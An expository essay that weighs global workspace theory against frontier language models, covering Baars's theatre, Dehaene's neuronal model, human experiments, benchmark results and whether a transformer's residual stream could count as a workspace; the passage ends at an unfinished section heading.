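# Frontier language models as a test of whether flexible problem solving needs a global workspace

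## What a global workspace is and how a transformer processes information

Global workspace theory is an account of how a mind with many specialised systems applies them to one matter at a time. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache later developed a version that experimenters could test in the brain. In both versions, specialised systems do most mental work in parallel and without awareness. A small store, the global workspace, holds a limited amount of selected information and makes it available to all of them. Proponents credit this arrangement with the human ability to handle tasks that no practised routine covers, and large language models have made it possible to test that view. These models produce text by predicting one fragment after another, and they solve many novel problems. Nearly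 all of them use the transformer, a network design that its inventors meant for translation, not as a model of the mind.

### Baars's theatre

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), which assesses AI systems against scientific theories of consciousness, illustrates the workspace with the planning of a dinner party. In a variation on this example, a host has promised six friends pasta with walnut pesto, and an hour before they arrive, one of them writes that she is allergic to nuts. The host has cooked hundreds of meals but has no habit for this situation. She looks in the fridge, remembers what the guest enjoyed last time, imagines a tomato sauce next to the other dishes, works out how long it would take and changes the plan. She has done each of these things before, but never in this combination.

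Baars (1997), in *In the Theatre of Consciousness*, asks why the brain has such a narrow conscious channel when its overall capacity is so large. People can keep about seven unrelated items in mind, or about four if they have no chance to rehearse them, and they can follow only one of two stories spoken at once. Yet the brain runs a huge number of specialised networks in parallel, with enormous joint capacity. He proposes that the narrow channel gives all these networks access to the same information.

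Baars explains this with the metaphor of a theatre. The stage is working memory, the short-term store in which people talk to themselves and picture things. Attention is a spotlight on the stage, and only what it lights is conscious. The audience in the dark is made up of unconscious specialists, each with its own skill, while other unconscious systems behind the scenes shape what appears. Many influences converge on the stage, and whatever reaches the spotlight then spreads to the whole audience. Baars adds that the message goes out globally but each specialist interprets it locally. In the host's case, the message is "no nuts". Her memory for recipes uses it to filter dishes, her sense of time uses it as a warning about the clock, and her language system uses it as something to mention when the guests sit down.

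Information also moves from the audience to the stage. An actor can ask a question, specialists in the audience work on it in the dark, and one of them comes on stage with the answer. For example, when the host wonders what else goes with pasta, "tomatoes" occurs to her, but she is not aware of the search that produced it.

Baars's 1988 book, whose core passages are reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), compares the workspace to a classroom blackboard and a television station. Specialists compete or cooperate for access to it, and different ones may lead for different jobs, so no single specialist gives all the orders. Dehaene (2026), in lecture slides on the model, describes the winner as a single coalition of processors, the only one that sends its output to the workspace at a given moment. Baars does not suppose that everything in the brain meets at one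 point, an idea that the philosopher Daniel Dennett mocked as the "Cartesian Theatre". The image of specialists around a shared board comes from computing. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* traces the term "global workspace" to artificial intelligence, where it meant a short-lived memory through which many specialised programs could cooperate on a problem.

### The neuronal version and ignition

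Baars described a psychological architecture and said relatively little about how the brain might implement it. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) proposed an implementation in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*. They began by observing that vision demands a great deal of computation but feels effortless, while taking 9 from 37 requires concentration. To explain this, they divided the brain into two computational spaces. The first consists of specialised processors with mostly local connections. The second, the workspace, consists of neurons whose long axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, link distant parts of the cortex. These workspace neurons are scattered through the cortex rather than gathered in a single centre, and are more numerous in parts of the prefrontal and parietal lobes.

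Five kinds of processor exchange signals with the workspace, and the host needs all of them. She uses perceptual circuits to see what is in the fridge, long-term memory to recall the guest's last visit, evaluation circuits to judge whether a dish appeals, and attention circuits to shift her focus from the phone to the shelf. Motor circuits, which include those for speech, let her act on the new plan and announce it.

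Selection works through signals that descend from the workspace neurons to the processors. In a computer simulation, Dehaene and his co-authors wrote the activity of an excitatory unit as

activity = sigmoid(A × F(D)),

where A is the unit's ordinary input, D is the input that descends from above, and the sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The function F equals 1 when D is zero, falls towards 0 when D is strongly negative and rises towards 2 when D is strongly positive. The workspace can therefore leave a processor's input alone, all but cancel it, or nearly double it.

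The simulated network performed the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word in ink of a different colour and must name the ink. Reading the word is the stronger habit, so the researchers gave the network stronger connections from words to spoken names than from colours to names. It read words correctly with its processors alone. When the rule changed to naming the ink, the network first made a run of errors. The activity of its workspace units then varied for about 30 trials before settling into a pattern that amplified the colour input and suppressed the word input. The host does something similar when she holds back the practised sequence for pesto and gives more weight to what is on the shelf. The simulation had only four colours and four words, and its makers called it partial and incomplete, but it is useful because its mechanism is explicit.

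The neuronal version also specifies how information enters the workspace. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) describes ignition as the sudden, coherent and exclusive activation of one subset of workspace neurons while inhibition silences the rest. A first wave of activity travels up from the sensory areas, and slower feedback connections then amplify the activity that produced it. If the signal is strong enough to reach the prefrontal cortex, the loop sustains itself and the content stays available. Otherwise the activity fades, although traces of an unseen stimulus can last for more than a second. Brain recordings from trials with and without conscious perception diverge abruptly about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus.

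Entry into the workspace is thus all-or-none. Suppose the host's phone buzzes faintly with the guest's message while she is talking to someone. Her auditory system may register a weaker or a stronger sound, but she either notices the buzz or misses it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split in the laboratory. When experimenters present the same stimulus exactly at the threshold of awareness, the brain's responses can fall into two separate groups instead of clustering around an intermediate value.

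Neuroscientists still disagree about which recorded signal marks this event. Mashour and his colleagues had previously favoured a late electrical wave, the P3b. But an earlier wave also accompanies awareness, and it alone remains when people report seeing a stimulus irrelevant to their task. The P3b might therefore reflect what the brain does with a perception afterwards. Their review leaves the question open.

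### The four conditions

Albantakis (2025) argues in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that global workspace theory lacks a clear set of necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness, and that nobody has defined "broadcasting" precisely enough to decide whether an arbitrary system has a workspace. Butlin and colleagues (2023) do not give a formal definition either, but they break the theory into four conditions that can be checked against a machine. The conditions grow more demanding from GWT-1 to GWT-4, and a system that meets more of them has more of the full architecture.

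GWT-1 requires several specialised systems, called modules, that can operate in parallel. The host's eyes, memory and imagination for tastes all qualify. The standard is deliberately loose, so a module does not have to be closed off from the rest of the system or have a function assigned to it before training.

GWT-2 requires a workspace with limited capacity. The workspace must hold less than the modules that feed it can hold between them. This creates a bottleneck, so the system needs an attention mechanism to choose what passes. Butlin and his co-authors give two reasons why a bottleneck could be useful. First, modules need fewer links to share information through one small store than to connect directly to each other. Connecting every pair among 20 modules takes 190 links, but connecting each module to a common hub takes only 20. Second, a narrow store forces the system to learn compact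 representations that many modules can use, such as the host's "tomatoes, enough for six" rather than the whole visual scene inside the fridge.

GWT-3 is global broadcast, which requires the contents of the workspace to be available to all modules, including those that process input. A one-way chain does not meet this condition, even if it has a bottleneck, because nothing flows back from the bottleneck to the input modules. The condition therefore requires recurrence, since the input modules must process information again using what the workspace holds. Butlin and his co-authors accept recurrence in an algorithmic sense, so a network can qualify by repeating an operation with the same weights in successive layers, without sending signals round a physical loop. For the host, broadcast means that "no nuts" changes how she sees the shelf, so a jar she would have reached for a minute earlier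 now looks like a hazard.

GWT-4 requires that what enters the workspace next depend on the system's current state as well as on new input, so that the system can query its modules one after another during a complex task. Seeing tomatoes prompts the host to query her memory about whether the guest likes them. The answer is yes, so it is worth estimating the cooking time next. If the answer had been no, she would have gone back to the fridge. The workspace holds the goal throughout, perhaps along with short summaries of her conclusions so far. Broadcast makes this kind of selection easy to build, but the system also needs suitable training to produce useful sequences of queries.

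Butlin and his co-authors treat ignition as part of the neuronal version and do not include it among the four. They leave open how closely selection and broadcast in another system must resemble the process in a human brain. They are also unsure about systems with several overlapping workspaces, or with a workspace that reaches most modules but not all, and about whether any particular set of modules is necessary. It is also unclear whether the decisive step is selection into the store or uptake by the modules that use its contents. Much of the disagreement over language models results from different answers to these questions.

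In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a system can use it freely in reasoning, in controlling action and in report, and an experience is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to have it. The host's knowledge of the allergy is access-conscious, and the small jolt of alarm she felt on reading the message is phenomenally conscious. Block thought that people might experience more than they can report, whereas Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, proposed that global availability is what people subjectively experience as a conscious state. Butlin and his co-authors read the theory as one about experience, since that was the topic of their assessment. Whether flexible problem solving needs a workspace is a question about function,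 so it concerns only access consciousness, whether or not any experience goes with it. Answering it would not settle whether having a workspace is enough for experience.

### How a transformer processes text

Suppose the host gives up on the fridge and types into a language model: "One guest is allergic to nuts. Instead of walnut pesto, serve the pasta with". The model works by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment of text. It should give "tomato" a high probability and "almonds" a low one.

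The software first splits the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and also takes account of the token's position in the text. At this stage the vector for "nuts" is the same whether the text is about an allergy or a hardware shop, so later computation has to distinguish the two meanings.

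That computation takes place in a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in 2020, has 96 layers and uses vectors of 12,288 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which then processes the vector at each position separately, using the same weights at every position. The weights are numbers that developers adjust during training, over vast amounts of text, to improve the model's predictions. They stay fixed in ordinary use.

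In attention, as Butlin and his co-authors describe it, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector from the vector at each position. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at the others to determine how much weight each position receives, then adds up the value vectors in those proportions. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

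For example, at the final word, "with", the query might match the key of "nuts" with a score of 2, that of "pesto" with 1 and that of "guest" with 0. A standard function called the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, here about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result is a blend of information from all three words, mostly from "nuts". Each layer does many such calculations in parallel, in units called attention heads, and each head has its own learned way of computing queries, keys and values. One head may bring in the allergy while another brings in the fact that the dish is pasta. The name "attention" can mislead, because Butlin and colleagues find only loose connections between this operation and attention in neuroscience, which researchers often attribute to recurrent signals from higher brain areas.

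A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes an output and adds it. If x₀ is the starting vector at some position, then

x₁ = x₀ + L₁,
x₂ = x₁ + L₂,

and so on up the stack. L₁ stands for what the first layer computes from the vectors at this position and the earlier ones, and L₂ for what the second layer computes from the updated vectors. (Strictly, the attention part adds its result first and the feed-forward part then adds its own.) After the last layer, the vector equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything that the layers have added along the way.

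Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, which stays the same width across all layers. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it. If an early layer adds the information that nuts are ruled out, a much later layer can use it directly, without the layers in between passing it on. Layers don't erase earlier contributions directly, but a later layer can cancel one by adding its opposite.

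One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. At the end, the model converts the top vector at the last position, here the one for "with", into a score for each token in the vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities. Within the pass, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, but never from a higher layer back to a lower one. In a standard transformer the number of layers is fixed, so the model takes as many steps to predict the next word of a nursery rhyme as to predict the next word of a difficult proof.

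The model generates longer texts by repeating this process one token at a time. The software picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted towards likely ones, and appends it to the text. If it picks "tomato", the next forward pass starts from the host's words plus "tomato" and yields probabilities for what follows, perhaps "sauce". A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes. Programs usually keep the keys and values from earlier positions in memory to save time, but they could recompute them from the text alone, so the only new information carried from one pass to the next is the token just chosen.

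## The claim that flexible problem solving needs a workspace

Whether language models challenge global workspace theory depends on what its proponents claim only a workspace can do. The 1998 simulation of the Stroop task by Dehaene and colleagues is a good starting point because they could see exactly when its workspace units were active.

On the routine tasks of reading words and naming plain colours, workspace activity died down without any loss of accuracy. Once the network had learned to name the ink colour instead of reading the word, any lapse in workspace activity led to an error, and each error set off a burst of new activity. Practice slowly strengthened the connections from colours to names and weakened those from words to names, until the processors could do the task without the workspace. But even plain colour naming needed the workspace if the network had to delay its answer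 until the colour had disappeared.

In the simulation, the workspace overrode a habit in an unpractised task and carried information across a gap in time, but this does not show that only a workspace could do so. Designers of earlier computer models of the Stroop task wired in units that encoded the rule, and Dehaene and his co-authors considered it an advance that their network learned the task without such units. *Apophatic science*, which examines what computer models can reveal about consciousness, describes the workspace in this network as a forum where reward and vigilance signals combine with input through reinforcement learning. On that reading, the simulation demonstrates one way to learn the task without explicit rules.

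Dehaene and Naccache made a broader case in 2001, in what they called a more speculative part of their paper. They tentatively identified three kinds of operation that seem to require consciousness: keeping information active for more than a moment, combining mental operations in a new way, and starting intentional behaviour spontaneously. In their account, the brain can run a series of operations unconsciously only if it already has suitably connected modules for every one of them, regardless of how difficult the operations are. The connections can come from evolution, development or practice. This is their explanation for why seeing can feel effortless while a simple subtraction does not.

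This makes flexibility relative to the problem solver. The dinner host had to think about how to replace the pesto, but a caterer who has dealt with nut allergies for twenty years might change the sauce while talking about something else. Differences in experience also complicate any comparison between people and language models. The models train on far more text than anyone could read, so a task that is novel for a person may be routine for a model.

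Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) extended the argument beyond humans in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* They argue that specialised subsystems are efficient, but each may interpret the situation differently, and an organism has to settle on one course of action. Their example is a thirsty elephant that walks straight to a water hole between 5 and 50 kilometres away. It has to pool what it sees, smells and remembers, choose the best option, stick to the choice and coordinate everything else it does with that goal. Bacteria may manage with sensorimotor systems that compete with each other, but they argue that such competition fails once an organism has to bridge a delay or hold back a short-term impulse for a better long-term result.

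The 2017 paper contrasts the elephant with a car whose fuel light has come on. The light works, and the navigation system may contain the location of every petrol station, but the car drives past them because neither part has access to the other's information. A workspace would make the warning available to all the car's systems. The paper places most deep-learning networks of the time in the same category as the car and compares them with unconscious processing in the brain.

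There are other candidates for this role besides a workspace. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, 2022) compares global workspace theory with two rivals. Information generation theory holds that consciousness serves to produce internal representations of things that are not present, and attention schema theory holds that it rests on a simplified model of one's own attention. All three theories connect conscious function to some aspect of domain-general intelligence. The paper also suggests that mental time travel, the ability to relive the past and imagine the future, draws on the abilities behind all three. So even if flexible intelligence and conscious function go together, the workspace might not be the part that flexible intelligence depends on.

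### Three strengths of the claim

These arguments support claims of different strength, and language models bear on them differently.

According to the universal claim, any system that solves problems flexibly must have a global workspace, whatever the system is made of. Dehaene and colleagues came closest to this claim in 2017, when they wrote that "any animal or autonomous AI system" must integrate the available evidence into a single decision, and that coherent planning requires a workspace architecture. The workspace is a proposed solution to the problem of integrating evidence. Their example of an elephant finding water shows that a successful animal has to pool information, choose and persist, but not that every mechanism capable of this has a limited store whose contents are broadcast to all modules.

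Comparisons between species offer limited support for this claim. Animals with greater cognitive sophistication may also have richer conscious experience, but *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, describes this evidence as partly circular, because people judge which animals are conscious partly by how clever they seem. Even a real correlation could be a coincidence, if evolution happened to produce both traits in the same organisms.

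The brain-like claim is more cautious because it covers only systems with many specialised modules that work in parallel and have few direct links to each other. These modules cannot use each other's results unless something connects them. If the human brain has this design, experiments on people can support the claim directly, but a language model can count against it only if it also consists of separate modules. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who contributed to the 2026 collection of commentaries on workspaces in language models, are not sure that it does. They think a model may instead contain many circuits that vary widely in how sophisticated and how integrated they are. They also suspect that several of the theory's architectural requirements are specific to humans.

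The efficiency claim is that a workspace is a good way to achieve flexible coordination, but not the only way. The saving in connections supports only this claim, since linking every pair of modules directly would take many more connections but is still possible. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and colleagues suggest that the workspace may be a "universal computational solution" on which brains and machines converge when they have to chain steps of reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on their own processing. Despite the word "universal", convergence also supports only the efficiency claim. If many systems arrive at the same design, it is probably useful and easy to reach, but there may be other designs that evolution and training seldom produce.

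One flexible system without a workspace would refute the universal claim. It would refute the brain-like claim only if it also consisted of weakly connected modules. The efficiency claim could still be true in either case, because testing it requires comparing how large systems with and without a workspace have to be, how much training they need and how often they fail.

### Evidence from experiments on people

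Several experiments compare what people can do with information they are aware of and information they are not. Dehaene and Naccache cite one by Merikle, Joordens and Stolz (1995), a variant of the Stroop task. Participants saw the word GREEN or RED, followed by a string of characters in one of these colours, and had to classify the colour. People are normally faster when the word and the colour match. In the crucial version, the two differed on 75 percent of trials, so red usually followed the word GREEN. Participants who could see the word used this pattern and became faster on mismatched trials. When a mask hid the word from awareness, participants remained faster on matched trials.

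Merikle and Joordens (1997) found the same failure with words outside the focus of attention. This suggests that masking is not the whole explanation, even if a masked word does leave a trace too weak to support any strategy.

Exclusion tasks also require people to act against what a stimulus suggests. Persaud and Cowey (2008), in *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision*, tested a man with blindsight on one. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but can still locate objects there when they have to guess. The man had to name a location where the target had not appeared. He could do this in his sighted field, but in his blind field he tended to name the target's actual location. The result comes from one patient, but it fits a wider pattern that Dehaene and Naccache describe. Some patients with blindsight point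 to objects as accurately as healthy people do, but never use what they detect in the blind field to start an action of their own.

Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, used a task closer to problem solving. Participants added 2 to a digit or subtracted 2 from it, then judged whether the result was larger than 5. When the digit was not consciously seen, they could do each operation separately at better than chance, but could not feed the result of one into the other. This is probably the most relevant result for the necessity claim, because chaining familiar operations is a large part of flexible problem solving, although the task needed only two steps.

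Other experiments concern the claim that unconscious information does not last. In eyeblink conditioning, a person hears a sound, feels a puff of air on the eye and eventually blinks at the sound alone. If the sound overlaps with the puff, this learning can occur without awareness. In trace conditioning, a gap separates the sound from the puff, and Dehaene and colleagues report that a gap of one or two seconds makes awareness necessary. In Clark and Squire's influential trace conditioning experiment (*Classical conditioning and brain systems*, 1998), only the volunteers who had noticed that the sound predicted the puff learned to blink at the sound.

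Delay has a similar effect on how people respond to visual illusions. People who reach quickly for an object open their fingers to nearly its true size, even when an illusion makes it look larger or smaller. Dehaene and Naccache point out that after a short delay the grip begins to follow the illusion, as if the accurate but unconscious measurement had faded.

In a later experiment, described in Dehaene's lecture slides (2026), Trübutschek and colleagues (2017) flashed a dot at one of 24 positions and masked it so that participants saw it about half the time. Participants had to indicate its position 2.5 to 4 seconds later, and they did better than chance even when they reported having seen nothing. Trübutschek and her co-authors explain this by temporary changes in the connections between neurons, which could preserve a location without continuous activity. If they are right, storing information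 for a few seconds does not require conscious access, although keeping it active and working with it may. This weakens the support that trace conditioning gives the necessity claim, and learning to blink at a sound involves little problem solving in any case.

Unconscious information can also influence control. The 2017 review by Dehaene and colleagues includes experiments in which unnoticed stimuli affected which task people prepared for and whether they held back a response. It describes these effects as small, variable and short-lived, but they show that the line between automatic and controlled processing is not perfectly sharp.

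Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, reported a more serious challenge. They showed problems such as 9 − 3 − 4 to one eye while rapidly changing patterns shown to the other eye kept the problem out of awareness, for up to two seconds in some experiments. Participants then read a visible number aloud, and did so faster when it was the answer. Solving such a problem takes two steps, so the result seemed to show the kind of chaining that Sackur and Dehaene had failed to find. But the effect appeared for subtraction and not for addition, which was odd because people usually find addition easier.

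Moors and Hesselmann (2018) reanalysed the data in *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*. They found mostly weak evidence that the hidden problems had any effect, and a direct test did not support the difference between subtraction and addition. They also cited a failed replication. Selecting participants after the fact because they scored at chance on an awareness test further weakens the evidence, since such tests are imprecise and some people who did see the problems will score at chance by luck. Moors and Hesselmann judged the evidence for unconscious arithmetic inconclusive, and it does not currently outweigh the results on chaining.

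These experiments vary what people are aware of, but none removes a workspace. Unless awareness consists in access to a workspace, as the theory proposes, these experiments don't show that one is necessary. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested the neuronal version of this proposal in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on what each predicted. The consortium then used three methods to record brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

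The results did not fully support either theory. As workspace theorists had predicted, frontal areas carried information about what participants saw and synchronised their activity with visual areas. The theorists had also predicted a second ignition when the picture disappeared, because the workspace would have to update its contents, but the researchers generally did not find one. The prefrontal cortex also carried little information about some features that participants consciously saw. Integrated information theory, which locates consciousness mainly in the back of the brain, predicted lasting synchronisation there, but this did not appear.

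Participants only had to look out for certain pictures, so the experiment did not test what a workspace contributes to problem solving. But it weakens the assumption that neuroscientists know how the human workspace behaves, especially the assumption that ignition marks every change in its contents. The other experiments still suggest that people need conscious access in order to chain operations and override habits. This supports the brain-like claim to the extent that conscious access depends on a workspace, but it has almost no bearing on the universal claim.

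### Three propositions that cannot all be true

Language models are a possible counterexample to the universal claim because they appear to combine flexibility with a very different architecture. The difficulty consists of three propositions, each of which has serious support:

- Flexible problem solving needs a global workspace.
- Frontier language models solve problems flexibly.
- Frontier language models have no global workspace.

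These three claims can't all be true if every system needs a workspace to solve problems flexibly. If only brain-like systems need one, all three can be true of models that are not brain-like. And if a workspace is just an efficient way to solve problems flexibly, a model can do so without one.

Someone who gives up the claim that all flexible problem solving needs a workspace has to explain what performs the functions of a workspace in language models. The human experiments would still be evidence, but only about one kind of brain. Flexible behaviour would also no longer be a reliable sign that a machine has conscious access to its own information.

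Critics can protect the theory by denying that the models are flexible and treating their successes as elaborate routine. To make this convincing, they have to name in advance a test that people pass and models fail. Otherwise they can reclassify any task as routine once a model solves it. Dehaene and Naccache's account makes this reclassification tempting, because it attributes whatever a system does without a workspace to connections that were already in place. If critics use that rule to decide which tasks count as flexible, no observation could contradict the claim that flexible problem solving needs a workspace.

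Alternatively, the models may have a workspace. Butlin and colleagues judged in 2023 that standard transformers do not, so anyone who thinks the models have one must either dispute their reasons or find it somewhere they did not look. It might be in particular representations inside the network, in the text a model writes while it reasons, or in the software around the model. But if "workspace" is defined so loosely that every flexible system has one, the claim that flexible problem solving needs a workspace would be trivially true. Defenders of the claim therefore need to define a workspace before they look for one.

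The propositions also conflict only if "frontier language models" means the same thing in each. The network running a single forward pass is a much smaller system than a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning and acts through a program that feeds results back to it. Most of the impressive results come from the larger system, and how much models can do without written reasoning is a separate question. So someone could consistently hold that the network has no workspace but the whole system does.

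### Whether frontier models solve problems flexibly

A test of flexibility should present tasks for which the system has no practised routine. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes close. It consists of small interactive environments, similar to video games, with no instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the environments.

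When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any frontier model, 0.50 percent (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 percent (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent using the Standard harness, the common software that connects models to the games. It scored much higher using a second harness with context-management features designed by OpenAI (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

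In March, a critic could have cited ARC-AGI-3 as a test that people pass and models fail. Six months later that argument was much weaker, although models still scored considerably below people on the Standard harness. The foundation does not publish the environments it uses for these scores, so models are unlikely to have memorised them. Developers can still train models on similar games, which may make some of the necessary exploration routine. But a player who learns general ways of exploring must still work out how to apply them to an unfamiliar game, as the host did with her knowledge of cooking.

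Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems. When the tier opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the original 50 problems. Epoch AI later published a corrected set of 43 in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on it in September 2026. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two percentages are hard to compare exactly because the problem set changed, but that change cannot explain such a large difference.

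These problems are much harder than the games, but they are not necessarily better evidence of flexibility. On Dehaene and Naccache's account, a difficult computation can run without a workspace if the system already has the right connections. A mathematical problem might need an original combination of ideas or a long series of techniques the model has practised many times, and we can't tell which from the final answer. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so prior exposure is a greater concern here than with the unpublished games.

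Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, raise this concern about benchmarks in general. They argue that a score reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to relevant material, and that outsiders cannot separate the two because developers do not publish their training data. They direct the argument against Chen and colleagues, who claimed in *Nature* that frontier models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence and that general intelligence should be judged by performance, not mechanism. The objection has less force where the tasks are new and the player must work out the rules, but it is a good reason not to treat every high score as a measure of flexibility.

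They also distinguish human-level intelligence, which is about how well a system performs, from human-like intelligence, which is about how it works, and regard the two as logically independent. The universal claim partly denies this independence, since it holds that flexibility at any level requires a particular human-like mechanism. Critics therefore cannot dismiss a model's success as mimicry without further argument. Subasioglu and Subasioglu define mimicry as reproducing the observable signs of a capacity without the mechanism that people ordinarily think it requires. If that mechanism is a workspace, calling the model a mimic assumes the universal claim, which the model's success puts in doubt.

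Open-ended research provides a stronger reason for doubt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

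In research of this kind, unlike in a benchmark, nobody has specified what a good answer looks like, so the researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running and what would make a result convincing. The agents' failure suggests that their flexibility is uneven, and that skill at carrying out a project does not guarantee good judgement about its direction. But the evidence comes from only two cases, both with models older than GPT-6 Astra. The standard is also very high, because most people could not satisfy published NeurIPS researchers either, and nobody concludes that they cannot solve new problems. Models do not have to be flexible in every field to count against the universal claim, and their results on unfamiliar games already make it difficult to maintain that they only repeat practised routines.

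## Whether the residual stream is a workspace

The residual stream is the obvious place to look for a workspace inside a language model. All the layers share this one vector and have no other way to pass information to each other during a forward pass. This resembles Baars's theatre, where one message on the stage reaches many specialists.

In 2023, Butlin and colleagues considered whether the residual stream is a workspace and rejected the idea, finding only a "relatively weak case" that transformer-based language models have any of the four workspace properties. In the argument they rejected, the parts of each layer could count as modules (GWT-1). The stream could count as a limited store because it has fewer dimensions than the components that read from it and write to it (GWT-2). Later attention heads can take what one layer adds and carry it to other positions, which looks like broadcast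 (GWT-3). What each layer adds depends on what the stream already contains, which looks like state-dependent selection (GWT-4).

### Which layers can use which results

Suppose a transformer with four layers, L1 to L4, processes the text "One guest is allergic to nuts. Instead of walnut pesto, serve the pasta with".

At the position of the last word, "with", L1 adds its output to the stream, where L2, L3 and L4 can all read it. L2's output reaches L3 and L4, and L3's output reaches only L4. No layer reads L4's output, because L4 is the last. Four layers could have 12 one-way connections between them. This model has six, all from earlier layers to later ones. A model with 96 layers also has exactly half of the possible connections.

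Attention between positions also moves information only to higher layers, and it lets "with" draw on "nuts" but not the reverse. When L2 works at "with", it reads the stream at "nuts" as L1 left it, before L2's own contribution. L1's output at "nuts" can therefore reach L2, L3 and L4 at "with", but not L1.

| Output of | Layers that can use it at the same position | Layers that can use it at later positions | Layers that can use it at earlier positions |
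|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L2, L3, L4 | L2, L3, L4 | None |
| L2 | L3, L4 | L3, L4 | None |
| L3 | L4 | L4 | None |
| L4 | None | None | None |

The table treats each layer as one unit. Within a layer, the feed-forward part can also read what the attention part has just added.

Suppose L3 works out at "with" that the replacement must not contain nuts. L4 can use this to make "almonds" less likely, but L1 and L2 have already processed "walnut" and "pesto" and will not process them again using L3's result. The dinner host could look at the shelf again, whereas L4 can affect L1 only through the token that the software picks and adds to the text, which is a route outside the network.

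### Two meanings of "module"

The case for the residual stream as a workspace depends on using the word "module" in two different senses. Simon and Long, who contributed to the 2023 assessment, call this an equivocation in their summary of it, *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*.

In one sense, a module is a component confined to a single layer, such as L2 or one of its attention heads. This kind of module is easy to distinguish from the stream, because L2 consists of its own weights and operations, while the stream is the vector that L2 reads and changes. But L2 receives nothing back from the stream after writing to it, and only modules in higher layers receive what it wrote. Simon and Long conclude that GWT-3 fails, because the contents of the supposed workspace are not available to all modules.

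In the other sense, a module is a process that extends over several layers. Suppose the model has a circuit for recalling recipes, with parts in L1 and L3, and another circuit in L2 that checks for allergens. The recipe circuit's L1 part adds "pesto" to the stream, the allergen circuit adds "contains nuts", and the recipe circuit's L3 part uses this to look for something else. The recipe module therefore contributes to the stream and receives something back. But its two parts also communicate through the stream, so its unfinished internal work sits in the same vector as the information it supposedly shares with all the other modules. Simon and Long conclude that nothing separates the workspace from the modules, so GWT-1 fails.

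The argument for a workspace therefore relies on two conflicting senses of "module". Modules must be confined to layers to be distinct from the stream, but they must span layers for there to be broadcast.

The objection to modules confined to layers is strong when every layer has its own weights. It would not apply to a transformer that ran its four layers twice with the same weights, because L1 would read what L4 had written. Butlin and colleagues would count this as algorithmic recurrence. Even a standard transformer might learn similar skills at several depths. If L1 and L3 both learned to recall ingredients, using them in turn would be a little like consulting one specialist twice. We can't tell from the architecture alone whether this happens, and Butlin and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes have to examine what a trained network represents internally.

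The objection to modules that span layers is weaker, because a circuit can use the residual stream without becoming part of it. The circuit might keep its intermediate results in directions of the vector that other circuits don't read, and put its conclusions in directions that many of them read. The shared directions could then be a workspace, while the private ones would belong to the modules. But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that the whole stream is a workspace in favor of a smaller candidate, such as the representations available for the model to put into words.

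It also matters which components are the best candidates for modules. Layers are poor candidates because they operate one after another rather than in parallel. Attention heads within a layer operate in parallel, but a single head usually performs a much narrower operation than anything a psychologist would call a specialist. Circuits may be closer to specialists such as the host's memory for recipes, but they can share components. This overlap alone does not rule them out under GWT-1's loose standard, but it makes it harder to say how many modules a model has or whether information has reached all of them.

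### How much the stream can hold

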